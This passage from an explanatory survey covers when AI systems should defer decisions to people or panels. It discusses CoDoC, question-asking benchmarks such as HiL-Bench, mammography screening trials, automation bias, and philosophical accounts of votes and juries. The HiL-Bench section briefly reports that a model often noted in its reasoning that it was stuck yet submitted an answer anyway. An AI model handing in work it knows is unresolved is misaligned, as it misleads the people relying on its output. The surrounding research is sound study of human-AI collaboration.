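One of their designs has three neural networks. The first predicts the correct answer from the case alone, which gives the expected result of deciding without help. The second predicts what the person would say, and the third predicts the correct answer from the case and the person's reply together. From these predictions, the system computes the value of information and queries the person if that value exceeds the query cost. The researchers compared training the networks separately with training them jointly to reduce the team's total loss from errors and query costs.

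They tested both versions on images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort galaxies into five classes. Averaged over a range of query costs, joint training cut the total loss by 39% with the simplest networks and about 9% with larger ones. On slides of lymph nodes from women with a history of breast cancer, the average reductions were about 5% with the simplest networks and 2% or less with larger ones.

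Joint training made the model more accurate on the slides that pathologists misread most often. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell within just 10% of the slides. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model got all of it right but made more errors on slides that the pathologists almost never misread. However, only 127 slides had pathologists' answers, so the difficult group had about 13, and some of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

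In the galaxy test, the system can ask a single volunteer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers counts as the correct answer. This is an early case of a deferral test that uses a group's judgment as the standard. As with the radiologists' consensus on chest X-rays, the records can't be used to test deferring to the group itself. This limitation does little harm with galaxies, because a galaxy's shape doesn't depend on what the volunteers think, and a sharper image could prove them wrong.

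### Breast screening in the UK

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic AI because of regulation or because the manufacturer keeps the model locked. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, a rejector that works on top of an existing model. CoDoC never uses the images themselves. For each past case, its training requires only the model's confidence score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease (Google DeepMind, 2023).

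CoDoC uses these records to estimate whether the model or the clinicians do better at each confidence score. A weight set in advance determines how much catching a cancer matters compared with clearing a healthy patient. CoDoC then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better, which might be those between 0.3 and 0.6.

Screening finds few cancers, and with few examples many different ranges fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC therefore lets each past case also count a little towards neighbouring scores. This turns scattered points into a smooth curve, and the places where it crosses zero mark out one range. With plenty of data, a plain search for the best cut-offs did just as well.

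In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram. The second can see the first one's opinion, and a third person may arbitrate. CoDoC treats the group's verdict as a single expert's answer. Biopsies over the following 39 months provide the ground truth.

CoDoC with deferral to double reading found about the same share of cancers as double reading alone in records from 25,856 women. Dvijotham and colleagues report that it cut clinicians' work by 66%, from an average of 2.1 readings per woman to 0.7. They also report 25% fewer false positives, but the drop is nearer 20% when calculated from their specificity figures of 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% with CoDoC.

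Recorded answers can also show that deferral would add little. Dvijotham and colleagues used records from Dhaka to test CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved three of them but not the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained the rule on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, the rule barely improved on the AI alone. A live trial of one rule could have shown only that that rule failed, without testing whether a better one would help.

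These results come from classifiers that are now several years old. Much of the recent work is on language models, which can ask for one missing fact instead of a whole diagnosis.

### Simulating the reply before asking

A language model can estimate a question's value without any recorded answers. In the medical task that Dong and colleagues used, the model first assigns a probability to each of 15 diseases. It then estimates how likely a patient with each disease would be to answer "yes" to a possible question, such as whether they have a fever. Weighting these estimates by the disease probabilities gives the overall chance of a "yes".

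Next, the program adds the question and an imaginary "yes" to the conversation and has the model state its disease probabilities again. It does the same for "no". The program then has all the numbers for the value-of-information formula. It asks the user the most valuable question, or stops if no question is worth its cost. Questions must have a short list of possible replies, because the program has to repeat this step for each one.

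The main rival is a confidence threshold, under which the agent keeps asking until its stated confidence in the best action is high enough. Dong and colleagues tried nine settings for their rival methods and compared their own method with the best, which gave the rivals the benefit of hindsight. In a guessing game that mixed animals with diseases, at a query cost of 0.01 per question, value-of-information questioning scored 14.14 and the best threshold 11.49. A separate set of results, for the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, shows what happens as questions become more expensive:

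| Query cost | Value of information | Best rival | What the best rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

At the highest query cost, the method did worse than never asking. If the probabilities were right, this would not happen on average, because the program asks only when the expected gain exceeds the query cost. The model probably overestimated the value of the answers, perhaps partly because its probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals. Consulting an assembly has a very high query cost, so a system that overestimates the value of its advice can lose more by asking.

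### Noticing that something is missing

Dong and colleagues gave their agents a prepared set of questions to choose from, but in ordinary work an agent first has to notice that it lacks something. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested this ability with 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half SQL database queries. In each task they hid three to five "blockers", which are pieces of information that the agent needs but can't find or guess. For example, a task might be to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database without any definition of "quick". Other blockers come from ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions.

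Many blockers become apparent only once the agent starts work. In the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions uncovered 61% of the blockers when it could explore the databases, compared with 11% when it had only the task description.

The agent can question a simulated colleague, which is another language model that compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the colleague returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

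The researchers scored the questioning with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision P is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall R is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Then

Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The ordinary average of the two would be 44%.

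The next table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask.

| Model | SQL, all supplied | SQL, must ask | Software, all supplied | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
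| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The fall is steep partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If it has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom asked questions and worked from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more, but often too broadly to get an answer. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A confidence threshold would not fix this last problem, because the model had already detected its uncertainty and did not act on it.

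Asking was easy to train. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also rewarded it for the share of blockers it found. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that training on one kind of task also improved questioning on the other.

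Instructions can matter as much as training. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) followed up with commercial coding tools in *HiL-Dynamics*. They told OpenAI's Codex that it must ask questions and would fail if it didn't. Its success rate rose from 7% to 53%, and the average number of questions it asked per attempt rose from about 0.5 to nearly 5. The best instructions they found for Anthropic's Claude Code raised its success rate only from 3% to 15%.

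Newer models have since closed much of the gap. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at about 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%. These scores are only roughly comparable with April's, because the leaderboard also lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38%, up from 24% for the two kinds of task combined. Some developers may also have trained on the benchmark's tasks or similar ones, since 200 of the 300 are public. Still, the best current models can often tell when to ask for a missing fact.

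The benchmark does not test whether agents can tell when to consult a group. Every blocker had to have a single unambiguous resolution, which excludes questions on which reasonable people would give different answers. The simulated colleague also replies instantly and always has the right answer. An agent trained on such a colleague has no reason to learn when a slow or divided group is worth consulting.

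### How real replies differ from simulated ones

Even a single person is a less reliable source of facts than a simulated user. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, set up 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which an operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. In 79 sessions, 19 people played the operator. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

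A gap of this size between simulated and real users can reverse a decision to ask. Suppose the missing fact is worth 15 to the agent and a reply without it is worth nothing. A question is then worth about 14 on average if 7% of replies omit the fact, as with the simulated user, but only about 8.6 if 43% do, as with the real one. At a query cost of 10, the agent should ask the simulated user but not the real one.

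Zhou used the recorded sessions to build a simulated operator that replies more like people do, then tested four leading language models with it. The models' questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan, only slightly more than the 32–41% they uncovered of similar-sounding facts that would not.

### Asking reviewers for part of a review

Peer review is closer to a collective decision, because several reviewers score each paper and often disagree. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) used about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. A language model rated every paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. The system then obtained the reviewers' judgements on a few of those aspects and predicted the average score they had given the paper.

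Tan and colleagues chose aspects where the AI's ratings could not predict the human judgements and where those judgements made a difference to the final score. There is no point in asking reviewers about an aspect of a paper that hardly affects their score, even if the AI judges it badly. A simpler rule, which picked the aspects where the AI and the reviewers were likely to disagree most, did worse.

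When asked directly for a score, GPT-5-mini was off by 1.9 points on average. A statistical model based on its separate ratings of ten aspects was off by about 0.7, and adding the reviewers' judgement on one well-chosen aspect brought the error below 0.55. With the reviewers' judgements on two or three aspects, most of the systems built on GPT models did about as well as a model that had their judgements on all ten. Systems built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose ratings were less accurate, needed four or five. Asking about the same aspects for every paper worked better than choosing different aspects for each one, probably because 3,400 papers were too few to learn how to choose them.

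The experiment does not show that reviewers could do only 20–30% of the work. Tan and colleagues call it an "offline approximation", because a language model extracted the judgements from finished reviews and nobody asked reviewers about single aspects. A reviewer has to read much of a paper to judge its originality, so dropping the other questions may save little time. A reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper may also judge its originality more harshly, so that the judgement on this one aspect partly reflects the overall verdict.

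The reviewers' average was treated as the correct answer, so the system was predicting a group's verdict from part of what the group had said. A town could use a similar method to learn which few questions to ask residents before deciding whether a full vote is needed.

### Answers given before any machine was involved

The UK readers read all the mammograms, most of which were normal, without an AI selecting cases for them. A reader who receives only the cases that an AI could not settle may look harder, or may suspect cancer too often. Recorded answers can't show whether people would answer the same way if they knew that the AI had passed them a case because it could not settle it.

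CoDoC sends roughly a third of cases to double reading, and its specificity is 0.8 percentage points higher than that of double reading alone. That advantage would disappear if readers responded by recalling only 24 more of every 1,000 healthy women among the deferred cases, though it would grow if they became more careful instead. Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies, which follow patients from the time the system is in use, are needed to confirm the benefit.

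Recorded answers would be hard to collect from an assembly. Testing a deferral rule with them requires a human answer to every case the rule might pass on, including routine ones, and nobody convenes an assembly to decide those.

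## Trials in which people receive the deferred cases

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports what seems to be the first experiment on whether people decide deferred cases the same way they would if no AI were involved.

The researchers showed 198 online participants photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each one contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, which were chosen so that its best guess was right for half of them. Each participant saw some photographs with a note that the model had deferred, some with its prediction, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants were right. The right-hand column is calculated from averages in the paper.

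| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants did 3.5 percentage points better when they were told only that the model had deferred than when they saw neither message. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the deferral message as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the researchers did not measure how long participants looked.

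Seeing the prediction made people less accurate overall. When participants saw only a prediction and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about half the time on the same photographs under the other conditions. Researchers call this tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong "automation bias". Correct predictions raised accuracy less than wrong ones lowered it, because people were already right about most of the photographs the model got right.

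The model was designed to defer on only 1% of photographs, so the 3.5-point gain would add three or four correct answers per 10,000 photographs. Participants had practised with the model, so they knew a machine was involved even when they saw neither message. The experiment therefore compares ways of announcing a deferral, and has no true baseline of people working without a machine. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts.

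A model's suggestions can help people on the deferred cases if the model is better than they are on those cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model got 37.7% of them right, while people answering alone got 28.4%, so handing these questions over would have lowered accuracy. People who saw the model's two likeliest answers got 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions, and they were not significantly better at catching the model's mistakes.

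### Clinicians who read that "the model defers to you"

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, did measure how people decide without a machine. In an online survey, 259 clinicians from nine US states each treated nine written cases, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this condition alone or together, and each has its own treatment, so every case required three decisions.

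The clinicians treated the first three cases before hearing about any AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. Of the clinicians, 125 chosen at random saw all the scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions, which the researchers could identify because they knew the correct diagnoses. The researchers also withheld a few correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld, to imitate a rejector that makes mistakes.

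The next table covers only decisions where the model's prediction was wrong or was one of those few. The false-negative rate is the share of needed treatments that clinicians did not give, and the false-positive rate is the share of unneeded treatments that they gave.

| | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
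| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The fall from 62% to 50% is another example of automation bias. Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. A test on recorded answers would have put accuracy on the withheld decisions at 62%, but the clinicians achieved 55%. That difference could be due to chance, but the rise in false negatives (undertreatment) from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues think that undertreating these patients may do more harm than overtreating them.

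Clinicians treated less when the AI abstained, and Jabbour and colleagues suggest this may be because the clinicians took "defers" to mean that the patient did not have the disease. The clinicians had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". If they still misread the message, a one-off warning is not enough.

Their other suggestion is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely if it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may think mainly about heart failure. This would explain why Bondi and colleagues found no such harm, since their model answered only one question about each photograph and could not draw attention to a rival answer. An experiment that withheld all three scores at once could help separate the two explanations.

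Experience with decision-support tools may also matter. Among clinicians who had used one before, the false-negative rate was only 2 points higher with predictions withheld than with no AI, compared with 13 points higher among the rest. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to formally test differences between subgroups.

The survey put no real patients at risk, and clinicians might read more carefully on a ward. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the missed treatments, although it did not lead to more unneeded ones.

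### When the deferred cases contain more disease

A rejector also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave three radiologists the mammograms of 758 women without telling them that half of the women had cancer. Years earlier, other radiologists had read the same scans in routine screening, where cancer is rare.

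| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half the women have cancer | 81% | 67% |
| The same list, with AI advice | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it. The shift remained after two radiologists discussed every scan that either reader had flagged. When the radiologists read the scans again with advice from an AI set up for routine screening, their decisions moved towards the AI's. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the advice, and found 16 that they had missed before.

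The effect should be much smaller in practice, because a real rejector would produce a list with far fewer cancers, and the study's radiologists had no earlier images to compare and no real patients to recall. But even a tenth of this 31-point fall in the share of healthy women cleared would cancel CoDoC's advantage in specificity on recorded answers.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Half the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. For the other half, an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. The AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself, so the trial tested how many people should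 read a scan rather than deferral in the strict sense.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer individual readings and found 29% more cancers, but the number of consensus meetings, in which two radiologists settled a difficult case together, did not fall.

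The last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening does not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are the best check on whether a screening method misses cancers. The trial showed, as intended, that the rate with AI-supported screening was at most 20% higher than with standard screening. The measured rate was 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so they do not establish a drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% drop clinically relevant, but points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

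These results cannot be attributed to routing alone, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists turned the marks on after their own first look, but they could see the risk scores throughout and were instructed to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Removing the second reader from most scans is unlikely to have increased detection, so the marks, the scores or the instructions probably helped radiologists find the extra cancers. To isolate the effect of routing, a trial would need a third group with routing but no marks or visible scores.

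The researchers showed radiologists the scores, hoping to create a "beneficial bias" that would make them more alert on high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on low-risk ones. MASAI's design therefore assumed that people would respond to the machine, whereas the recorded tests assumed they would not. The radiologists did not simply follow the scores, and recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top group.

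Detection increased by 20% among the first 80,000 women and by 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the system and perhaps coming to trust it more.

### Scans that no person reads

A 2026 study from Córdoba, Spain, came closer to true deferral. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it followed 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, the system classed low-risk scans as normal and nobody read them. Two radiologists read each of the other scans with AI support. Compared with standard double reading, this strategy cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

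The recall rate also rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or seven more recalls per 1,000 women. One of those seven found a cancer, so each additional cancer came with about six additional false alarms. Researchers can't tell from the number of cancers found how many the AI missed among the scans that nobody read. To learn that, they have to follow those women for years, as they did in MASAI.

Like the tests on recorded cases, these trials show that AI can greatly reduce the number of readings. But false positives, which fell with CoDoC, stayed level in MASAI and rose by about 14% in Córdoba. Neither trial used CoDoC, so they don't refute its result, but it would be unwise to count on fewer false positives until a trial has shown them.

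Tests on recorded cases can be misleading about the machine's performance too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. When researchers then ran it alongside live screening at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that the system's threshold needed recalibrating.

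### Measuring what deferral achieves

The operators of a running deferral system will want to know how much the deferrals improve its decisions. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) sets out what operators can learn about this from the data they have.

In the easier situation, the operator knows both the person's answer and the machine's answer for every deferred case. This is realistic for an online platform, which can run its model on a post even after sending it to a moderator. If the correct answers are also known, then

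effect on deferred cases = the person's accuracy on them − the machine's accuracy on them.

In the earlier example, a rejector deferred 300 of 1,000 scans. The machine would have been wrong on 70 of those and the doctor was wrong on 20, so deferral raised accuracy on them by 16.7 percentage points. Most studies report only the improvement over the whole set, which is 5 points here. Palomba and colleagues proved that this figure always equals the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share deferred, which is 30% here. The overall improvement is therefore small when deferral is rare, even if deferral greatly helps the patients whose cases are deferred.

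An operator can also calculate the effect for separate groups. On one set of chest X-rays, deferring about 20% of cases raised accuracy by 26 points for men. The gain for women was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The harder situation is one in which the operator has only the person's answers for deferred cases and only the machine's answers for the rest. A hospital that hands its clearest scans to an AI no longer knows what its doctors would have said about them. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a threshold. The rejector gives each case a score and defers those above the threshold. Cases just above and just below it should be almost equally difficult, so

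effect at the threshold = the person's accuracy just above it − the machine's accuracy just below it.

Suppose doctors are right on 88% of the scans just above the threshold and the machine is right on 80% of those just below. Deferring borderline scans then raises accuracy on them by 8 points. The hospital should defer more scans if the query cost is less than 0.08 errors and fewer if it is higher. This is Chow's reasoning with measured accuracies in place of the machine's own probabilities.

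The comparison is valid only if neither the doctors' accuracy nor the machine's jumps at the threshold for some other reason. It gives no information about cases far from the threshold, where deferral may do much more good or harm. It also needs many cases close to the threshold. When Palomba and colleagues applied it to four real datasets, most estimates could not be distinguished from zero, partly because the samples were small.

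In a live system, doctors' answers to deferred cases already include any reaction to the deferral, so both methods measure what the system achieves. Neither can show how the doctors would have answered without the machine, or whether a different message would help. Finding that out requires varying the message at random, as Bondi and colleagues did.

The framework also assumes that deferring one case does not change the answers to others. The mammogram study in which half the cases were cancers gives reason to doubt this. If a hospital changes its threshold and sends more healthy women to its radiologists, the radiologists may become less suspicious of every case they read. The effect measured at the old threshold would then be a poor guide to the effect at the new one. Palomba and colleagues leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work.

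### A panel that knows the machine could not decide

None of these trials involved a citizens' panel. The closest equivalents are hospital procedures for resolving disagreements between two readings of a scan. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, an AI replaced the second reader, and 22 human readers settled 8,732 disputed cases. They overruled many of the AI's mistaken recalls, but also some of its recalls of women who later turned out to have cancer. A panel that reviews an AI's advice may also reject some good advice along with the errors.

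A panel told only that the machine could not decide may still take this as a hint. Some clinicians seem to have read an abstention as a reason not to treat. Similarly, a panel deciding whether to close a street to cars might conclude that the case for closure is weak and leave the street open. Or its members might consider the question more carefully, as Bondi and colleagues think their participants did. The two experiments suggest different effects, and neither involved a group or a question of values.

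A system that predicts verdicts would mostly refer questions on which the vote would be close, so even a small shift could change a panel's verdict. If 520 of a town's 1,000 residents would support a closure, it fails once 21 of them change their minds. In the survey of clinicians, abstention led them to miss 11 more of every 100 treatments that patients needed. No later test would show that the wording of a referral had tipped a vote, whereas a biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong to clear a scan.

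An organiser could test for such an effect by telling half of the panels why they had received the question and comparing the two halves' votes. This would be expensive, because the organiser would need about 1,600 people in each half, or more than 30 panels of 100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. Panel members also influence one another, which raises the number further. Testing the wording first on individuals in a survey would be much cheaper, though people may react differently after discussing it.

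Another option is to refer questions by a fixed rule, such as sending every proposed street closure to a panel. Members would then learn nothing about a closure's merits from the fact that it was referred. But the town would pay for panels on closures whose outcome the machine could have predicted with confidence, which is the expense that deferral is meant to avoid.

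## Arguments about verdicts that have no independent answer key

A radiologist can misread a scan, but it is less clear whether a town can be wrong when it votes to close a street. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, described three ways a procedure can relate to a right result. When people divide a cake, equal shares are the right result however it is cut, and having the cutter take the last piece guarantees them. A criminal trial also has a right result independent of the procedure, which is to convict the defendant only if guilty, but no trial can guarantee it. In gambling, no result is right independently of the bets, and whatever the players end up with is fair if the bets were fair.

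*A Theory of Justice* contrasts a criminal trial with a series of fair bets. A fair trial can still reach the wrong verdict, because whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on what the jury decides. The result of fair bets is fair because of how it was reached, and there is no separate standard to check it against. Reading an X-ray is like the trial, since the patient either has the disease or doesn't, whatever the radiologist concludes. Philosophers disagree about whether a vote is more like the trial or the bets. If it is like the trial, an expert is right when their answer matches a correct answer that exists independently of the vote, but if it is like the bets, an expert can only be right about what the vote will produce.

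### Verdicts as evidence of a correct answer

If a vote is like a trial, the verdict is evidence about an answer that was correct before anybody voted. The best-known argument that it is good evidence is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

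A majority's accuracy can rise more slowly with group size than people expect. If 1,000 people are each right 51% of the time, the chance that the majority is right is about 73%. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses this example but describes the majority as almost certain to be right. It takes about 10,000 such people to reach 98%.

The assumption that voters are independent is also hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee independence, because people who never influence one another may still rely on the same misleading report. Suppose the shared evidence is sound on 90% of questions, where each voter is right 65% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each voter is right only 40% of the time. If the votes are otherwise independent, the majority's accuracy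 approaches 90% rather than 100% as the group grows.

| Number of voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 11 | 79% |
| 101 | 90% |
| 1,000,001 | 90% |

A panel of about 100 is then as accurate as a national vote, at a small fraction of the query cost. Even a system that is 95% sure of its own answer may need one of them, because it may have learned from the same misleading report.

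On this view, the system still follows the usual deferral rule and compares its own chance of being right with the body's. The body's 90% is hard to justify, though. A radiologist's accuracy can be estimated from a record of checked scans, but if nobody ever finds out whether a town chose correctly, its accuracy has to come from assumptions like those in the table.

It may also be unclear which question a verdict is meant to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether voters in a presidential election are judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Similarly, a decision about closing a street could depend on whether closure would reduce accidents, which a trial could reveal, or on whether most residents want it, which a vote comes close to settling.

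Estlund thinks votes do have correct answers, but rejects the jury theorem as a reason to trust the results. Many political choices have more than two options, and voters who share a prejudice can be right less often than a coin toss. But Estlund denies that fairness alone explains why votes matter. A coin toss is also perfectly fair, since everyone has equal (zero) influence on the result, and it is much cheaper than an election. If people would still object to governing by coin toss, that must be partly because they expect votes to produce better decisions.

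Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, is modeled on the jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner is innocent should not open the cell, and a vigilante should not punish someone a jury has acquitted. The verdict binds them even if it is wrong, because it came from a procedure that tends to find the truth and that people can generally accept, leaving aside objections from the crazy or vicious.

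This view changes the deferral rule. If a system is right 95% of the time and an assembly 80%, the ordinary rule has the system decide. Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge a fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund was writing about rule by human experts, but the objection applies equally to machines. Accuracy can help choose between procedures that people could accept, but a more accurate system gains no authority if people could reasonably refuse to be ruled by it.

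### Verdicts that settle what is right

If a vote is instead like fair betting, the body cannot err. The deferral rule then seems to reduce to Chow's, as it did for the town treated as a single expert. The system should ask only when its chance of mispredicting the verdict exceeds the query cost.

Rawls's account does not allow this step, because it holds that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair "only when it is actually carried out". Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, he argues, so if a possible result were enough, almost any distribution would be fair. That argument is weaker against a good predictor, which picks out the one result that would have occurred. But suppose two people agree to bet $100 on a coin toss, and a machine that can predict the toss perfectly moves the money without one. The loser can fairly complain that they agreed to settle the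 bet by a toss rather than a forecast.

Rawls applied the idea to the distribution of income and wealth, and the passage does not discuss votes. Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, applies a similar idea to democracy. On this view, a decision is legitimate if it results from a process that meets certain conditions of political and epistemic fairness, with no separate standard for good outcomes. A forecast would presumably fail those conditions, however accurate.

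The premise that the body cannot err leads to Chow's rule only if nothing matters about a verdict except which option it selects. Accepting this assumption means treating the vote as a measurement of what residents would choose. The answer key is then the result of the vote they would have held, and the system can be wrong about that result.

### When two panels would disagree

There may be no single verdict to predict when a panel is drawn by lot. *Punitive Damages* describes two identical lawsuits against BMW, heard by the same judge in Alabama. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

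Suppose each panel a town might draw independently chooses option A with probability 0.9 and option B otherwise. Two panels both choose A 81% of the time and both choose B 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. A system that always predicts A matches a panel 90% of the time.

The system therefore predicts a panel's verdict better than a second panel would, but this is a very low bar because it requires no understanding of the question. If each panel independently chooses A with probability p, two panels agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is less than p when p is between one half and 1. At p = 0.6, two panels agree 52% of the time, while always predicting A is right 60% of the time. The second panel does worse because it sometimes chooses the less likely option.

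Whether the town can skip the panel depends partly on why some panels choose B. One panel in ten may, by chance, contain more opponents than supporters. No system could then predict verdicts better than 90% of the time, and a verdict for B would mostly reflect who was drawn. Alternatively, every panel might choose A on nine streets out of ten and B on the tenth, because ambulances use that street. A system that overlooked the ambulances would still match 90% of verdicts, but any panel would have caught each of its mistakes.

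The town can distinguish between these explanations by convening two panels on each question. If verdicts depend on who happens to be drawn for a panel, fifteen questions will produce at least one disagreement about 95% of the time, whereas if they depend only on the question, there will be none. Thirty panels would be expensive, but the town would learn whether a better system could do the panels' job.

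If the variation is pure luck, a panel adds little information, and the case for skipping it is strongest. But if the town always chooses A, the people who prefer B never win, when they would otherwise have won one question in ten. *Second-Order Diversity Revisited* (Abramson, 2014) examines the legal scholar Heather Gerken's defence of such variation between juries. Most people regard the variation as a fault because like cases should be treated alike. A town that cares most about consistency could reasonably always choose A, but residents who lose every time as a result have a good reason to want the draw.

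### What can be measured without an answer key

In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online jury on a similar case, changing the pseudonyms that jurors saw so that they would not realise they had met before. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the study involved 1,403 people and 259 trials. Juries were consistent with their earlier decisions about 63% of the time, compared with about 46% when the researchers combined the votes of people who had not deliberated.

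Juries were as consistent as individuals, which surprised the researchers. But this was partly because discussion strengthened whatever view most jurors held at the start, so a body can be consistent without having weighed the arguments well. Because the same people came back, the 63% does not measure how often two different juries would agree.

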